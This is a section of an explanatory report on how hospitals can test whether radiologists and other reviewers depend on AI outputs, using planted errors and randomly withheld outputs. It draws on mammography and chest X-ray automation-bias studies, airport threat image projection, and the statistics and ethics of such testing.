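A stored screenshot records much of this, but it will not show marks the reader opened and closed earlier. In cytology, the laboratory should also keep the positions of the fields the device selected. Otherwise, an auditor who finds abnormal cells on an old slide cannot tell whether the screener failed to recognize them or the device never showed them to her.

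## Tests with planted errors and withheld outputs

A planted error is a deliberately wrong machine output, or a test case with a known answer, that a tester inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the tester chooses the error in advance, this method can distinguish copied mistakes from independent ones better than an audit of past cases can. The tester can also withhold the output on randomly chosen cases and compare decisions made with and without it.

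### Why a planted error needs a baseline

The tester has to subtract the errors that readers make without seeing the output, as with the NHS eye-tracking figures. If radiologists call 10 of 100 mammograms with cancer normal when they see no output, and 35 when the display wrongly labels all 100 normal, the false output accounts for roughly 25 of the 35 errors.

The tester should count only errors that match the output. If the software falsely marks the left breast and the radiologist recalls the woman for a harmless spot in the right, the radiologist is wrong but has not followed the software. The 25 is also a net figure, because a radiologist who distrusts the software might search harder in response to a "normal" output, and any cancers found that way lower the count.

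The definition of independence covers what reviewers do both when the output is different and when it is absent. Planted errors test the first case and withheld outputs test the second, so neither test is enough alone.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

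| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the machine's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong.

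The excess of matching errors can't be calculated from these figures, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. If the most experienced group would have scored 65% alone, the correct suggestions raised its accuracy by about 17 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 20. If it would have scored 80% alone, nearly all of the gap came from wrong suggestions lowering its accuracy. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the other 28, though difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists.

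### A wrong output after a correct first opinion

In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues tested whether showing the output later helps. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. At least a month passed between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

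In some cases, radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of the 180 readings where it was wrong (36.1%). In others, they formed an opinion before seeing the recommendation, and they abandoned a correct opinion for a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

The two rates measure slightly different things. Some radiologists in the first group might have chosen the wrong category without help, so the 36.1% may include errors that the AI did not cause. The 33.9% counts only changes from a correct opinion, so it excludes those errors. It may understate how often radiologists abandoned correct opinions, since some of the 180 first opinions were probably wrong. If 86% were correct, as in the unaided readings of the unaltered cases, radiologists abandoned about 39% of their correct opinions.

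Recording an opinion first therefore preserves evidence of that opinion but does not prevent a wrong final decision. A hospital that locks the first read would have a record of each of those 61 reversals, and someone could review them before the patient received a result. If the radiologist sees the output first, the same error looks like ordinary agreement. Pesapane's team favours having radiologists first read the case unaided and document their impression, and training them on cases where radiologists and AI disagree.

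The experiment took place at one centre, half the cases were malignant, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be. The researchers present their results as a demonstration that the effect exists and can change, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening. Each experience group had only two radiologists. The least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations that came first and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%, a difference of seven readings out of 60.

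### Whether heatmaps help

With heatmaps, the two rates in Pesapane's experiment fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The odds of following a wrong recommendation were about 62% lower with heatmaps in the raw counts, but 44% lower after statistical adjustment. The heatmap session also came last, after the radiologists had already read the mammograms twice.

An earlier and larger experiment found little benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate both breasts in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists received only the suggestions, some could also open a heatmap, and others had a heatmap and numerical details about the case. In a second part, radiologists first watched a video that praised AI, criticized it or did both. They tended to follow the suggestions,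 right or wrong, whatever explanation or video they had received.

How the heatmaps were made may account for some of the difference. In the 2023 study, a senior radiologist drew them by hand. Pesapane's team generated them from the AI model but altered the recommendation separately. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original analysis, it could have given radiologists a clue that the recommendation was wrong, which a real software error would not do. A hospital that wants to know how much its radiologists depend on a product should therefore plant errors that resemble the product's real ones, in the display the radiologists normally use.

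The tester also has to choose the right decision to score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, some residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A test that scored only the category would have missed this effect.

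### Disagreeing when the output stays on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping AI results on file affects how radiologists respond to them. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The experiment included a baseline without AI. Half the patients had lung cancer.

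The first session had no AI. For the other three, one of the researchers chose the "AI" results, labeling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The experimenter told the radiologists whether the results would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In the last session, the results would stay on file, and the display also showed a box around any area labeled suspicious.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
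|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without any AI, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of these healthy patients. The false result added about 35 points, so only part of the 86% in the right-hand column reflects deference to the AI.

Radiologists ordered more unnecessary scans when they believed the AI result would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with the AI on record, since agreeing looks safer in a lawsuit.

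To verify reviews, an auditor needs the hospital to store what the software displayed, but radiologists who know this is stored may follow the software more. Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, argues that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Both could be true, because the effect of accountability depends on whether radiologists must explain every decision or only those that overrule the software.

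The experiment used results from only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who suspected that they were studying the radiologists' behaviour. The figures for missed cancers come from four X-rays read by all five, or 20 readings per session. No patient could be harmed and nobody could sue, so the experiment could only imitate the pressure of a permanent record.

Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Alberdi that avoids the problem of readers remembering the images. One group read mammograms with detection software and another read them without it. On cancers that the software had missed, the group with the software reported cancer 21% of the time and the group without it 46%. However, with separate groups, one may contain better readers.

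### Wrong opinions from software and from colleagues

Reviewers do not always defer to software more than to people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the researchers randomly assigned whether second readers saw the marks of a radiologist or of software. The second readers overturned wrong opinions about twice as often if they came from the software. (Strictly, the odds were about twice as high.)

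Most of this difference came from false alarms. Second readers dismissed 63% of the software's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. They had attended a short session on how the software performs and where it tends to fail, which may have helped. Telling them that the first reader was software raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

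Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct marks on cancers. Counting human and software first readers together, they corrected only 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers. The experiment cannot show how many of the remaining errors they copied, because nobody tested the second readers without a first opinion in view.

The result concerns one product, and at least one of the researchers works for its maker. The product raised more false alarms than the human first readers did. A radiologist who has seen many false alarms from a product may be quick to dismiss its marks but still trust it when it marks nothing. A hospital should therefore plant both false marks and missed findings, and report the results for each separately.

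AI errors may mislead even reviewers who know that AI can be wrong. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI model's erroneous advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Planting cases in routine work

Readers in an experiment know they are taking a test. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed how much this setting can matter, although it was a study of the rarity of cancer, not the influence of software. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in the session, where cancer was common.

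Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can hide about eleven test cases a month among real ones. To test dependence on software, the hospital would also have to attach a wrong machine output to each test case, which Evans and colleagues did not need to do. Published examples of this in everyday clinical work are hard to find. The closest medical practice may be the Welsh cytology laboratories' use of known positive slides, which tested attention rather than reliance on a machine.

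Planted cases might also make radiologists more careful, though the evidence is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared inserted test cases with ordinary double screening in two laboratory experiments. In the first, the test cases changed how readily participants reported a tumour, but neither experiment produced convincing evidence that participants became better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

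In the ICO's oddly worded "mystery shopping" option, reviewers receive misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this would test whether a reviewer who disagrees can be persuaded to change her mind. A reviewer who agrees with every output would never receive the misleading information, so an organisation worried about rubber-stamping should also plant errors in the outputs.

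### What airports have learned

Airport security has used planted cases for more than twenty years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that would insert fictional threats into X-ray images of bags and record how security staff responded. The method is called threat image projection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport. The threat image projection system had planted about 1.2 million images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items in 2.9% of the bags that 728 screeners examined. When a screener pressed the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately showed her whether it was planted. If it was, she had to examine the image again without it, so that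 a planted gun could not distract her from a real one.

The researchers measured how reliably the scores separated better screeners from worse ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 planted images per screener in the earlier years. By the last six months it took 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all the images and their scores differed less. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images.

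Screeners who did well on planted images also did better on a more realistic test. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and the screeners caught 79% of them. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real objects, probably in part because some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic.

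Airport tests measure whether screeners find threats, not whether they follow a machine, and the X-ray machines in this study did not detect explosives automatically. Hospitals can still use the method of hiding tests among real cases and the system for removing them afterwards. Airports have a big advantage because each screener sees enough bags for the tests to produce hundreds of results in six months while remaining rare.

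A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 30 cancers at the rate in the German study. If her hospital planted another 30, each with a false "normal" tag, it would double the number of cancers she saw. The software would have tagged about 2,850 of her real cases normal, so the planted errors would make the tag wrong about 1% of the time. In the German study, there was about one confirmed cancer per 5,800 examinations tagged normal. If she noticed the difference, she would have good reason to rely on the tag less, and the test would have changed the reliance it was meant to measure.

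### Withholding outputs at random

Withholding outputs tests the radiologist without showing them false information. The software analyses every case but hides its result on a random share of them, and the hospital stores the hidden results. Among the cases that the software classed as normal, the hospital can then compare how often the radiologist found something suspicious when the result was hidden and when it was visible.

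A single radiologist often reads too few cases for these tests to be conclusive. Suppose the hospital hides the output on a tenth of her 5,000 cases, including about 285 that the software has cleared. If she finds something suspicious in 5% of cleared cases when the output is hidden and in half as many when it is visible, she will flag about 14 of the 285, compared with about 7 if the output had been visible. A count of 14 typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so one year's results might not reveal the difference. Ten radiologists together would flag about 142 instead of 71, which would be clear evidence about the department but not about any one of them.

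Even a large sample would contain very few cancers that the software had wrongly tagged "normal". Withholding the tag therefore measures how it affects decisions in general, most of which concern healthy women. It provides little information about the software's rare dangerous errors, so a hospital needs to plant errors to study those.

Withholding outputs may also deprive some patients of a benefit. If AI support helped as much as in the MASAI trial, a programme of 100,000 women that withheld it from 5% of them would find about seven fewer cancers among those 5,000. Some of those cancers might have been harmless, and the trial also changed the reading procedure, so the AI display may not account for the whole benefit. Still, a programme should weigh that number before hiding outputs only to check its staff. The loss would be smaller if a second radiologist read the withheld cases with the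 software.

The radiologist's unaided performance can also change over time. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI after they began using AI routinely. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. But if software does erode skill, a baseline from before its introduction would overstate how well radiologists now perform alone, whereas randomly withholding the output provides a current baseline.

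### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a hospital plants 30 wrong outputs among a radiologist's cases over a year. Colleagues who read the same 30 cases without seeing the outputs make the same errors 10% of the time. An independent reader would therefore match about three of the 30 wrong outputs, and the hospital investigates anyone who matches seven or more.

An independent reader has about a 3% chance of matching at least seven planted errors. The reader in the earlier example who copied a quarter of the outputs would match 32.5% of the planted errors and have about a 90% chance of reaching seven. The test is less likely to detect milder dependence, and it can fail badly if the baseline is wrong.

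| Reader | Chance of matching each planted error | Chance of matching 7 or more of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 10% | 3% |
| Copies 10% of outputs | 19% | 34% |
| Copies 25% of outputs | 32.5% | 90% |
| Never copies, but the cases are harder than the hospital thinks | 20% | 39% |

The reader in the last row is fully independent but more likely to be investigated than the reader who copies 10% of outputs. A baseline taken from the software's validation study could easily be wrong by this much, so the hospital has to measure the baseline on the planted cases themselves, with readers of similar skill.

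A shorter test misses more copying. With 10 planted errors, the hospital would have to set the limit at four matches to keep false alarms below 5%, and it would then have only a 42% chance of catching the reader who copies a quarter of outputs. Testing many people makes a false alarm more likely. In a department of 12 fully independent radiologists, there is about a 27% chance that at least one matches seven or more of the 30 planted errors.

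Thirty planted errors can be enough for the hospital, although airports need 100 or more, because the hospital only wants to know whether a radiologist's matching rate is well above a known baseline. Thirty are too few to rank its radiologists. If a radiologist matches 10 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for her true matching rate runs from about 17% to 53%. By the copying formula, she could be copying anywhere from 8% to 48% of wrong outputs.

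The choice of cases also affects the result. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the more experienced of the two readers changed her assessment from positive to negative after seeing the AI information in 97 of the 201 examinations she had rated 3 for suspicion, and in 5 of the 50 she had rated higher. A hospital that planted false "normal" tags on obvious tumours would therefore find much less dependence on the software than one that planted them only on borderline cases.

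### Patient safety, consent and recognizable tests

The safest planted case is an old one with a known outcome, entered under an invented name. Nobody is waiting for the result, so no patient is harmed if the reviewer copies the planted error. Reading 30 such cases a year would take a radiologist 15 minutes, at 30 seconds each. The hospital would have to keep the cases out of its statistics and bills and make sure no letters are sent to the invented patients.

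Planting a false output on a real patient's current case is much harder to justify. If a radiologist copied a false "normal" and the correction failed, the hospital would have caused a missed cancer to test its staff. Immediately repeating the examination works as a precaution at airports because the system corrects the screener within seconds. A hospital would have to intercept every affected report before it reached the patient or another doctor, so randomly withholding outputs is a better choice for real patients.

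Staff need to know that tests will take place, but not which cases are tests. The airport screeners in Buser's study knew that the system monitored them. Bernstein and colleagues deceived their participants about the purpose of the experiment. They could do this because they had an ethics board's approval, the participants were volunteers, and they gave a full explanation afterwards. An employer that deceived its radiologists in the same way could lose their trust. It should at least tell them how it will use the results. A test with 30 cases is too imprecise to justify discipline without further evidence.

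Test cases can be easy to recognize. A radiologist may notice that a woman has no earlier mammograms on file, or that the images come from a machine the hospital replaced years ago. An insurance physician who receives a planted file in which the drafted refusal is wrong may call the treating doctor and discover that the patient does not exist. The call would show that he was not copying the draft, but it would also end the test, and his colleagues would soon hear about the planted file. Airports regularly replace some of their test images for this reason, at least 10% a year at the airport in Buser's study.

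Test results are hard to interpret once reviewers suspect a test, because some will take more care than usual and others may relax if they are sure that a case is not real. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may also wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. Immediate feedback in a hospital could have the same effect, although radiologists would probably also learn from seeing the errors they missed.

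### From a reader's average to a single case

Tests with planted errors or withheld outputs estimate how much a reader depends on the software on average, over cases like those in the test. They cannot establish whether she reviewed a given past case independently. If a reader copies the output in a quarter of cases and decides the rest herself, the test does not show whether she copied it for a particular patient.

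The result can still change how likely copying seems. Suppose a radiologist missed a patient's cancer, the software had also called the mammogram normal, and tests suggest that she copies a quarter of the software's outputs. For every 1,000 wrong outputs, she would copy 250 and independently make the same mistake on 75 of the other 750, so about 77% of her matching errors would be copies. When the software was right, only about 27% of her agreements would be copies, because she would usually have reached the correct answer alone.

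Even the 77% is uncertain. If the estimate came from 10 matches in 30 planted errors, its confidence interval runs from about 47% to 90%. It also assumes that the radiologist worked that day as she did during the tests, and that the missed cancer was about as difficult as the planted ones. A patient's lawyer could reasonably use such a figure to demand the access log and any first opinion she had recorded for that case.
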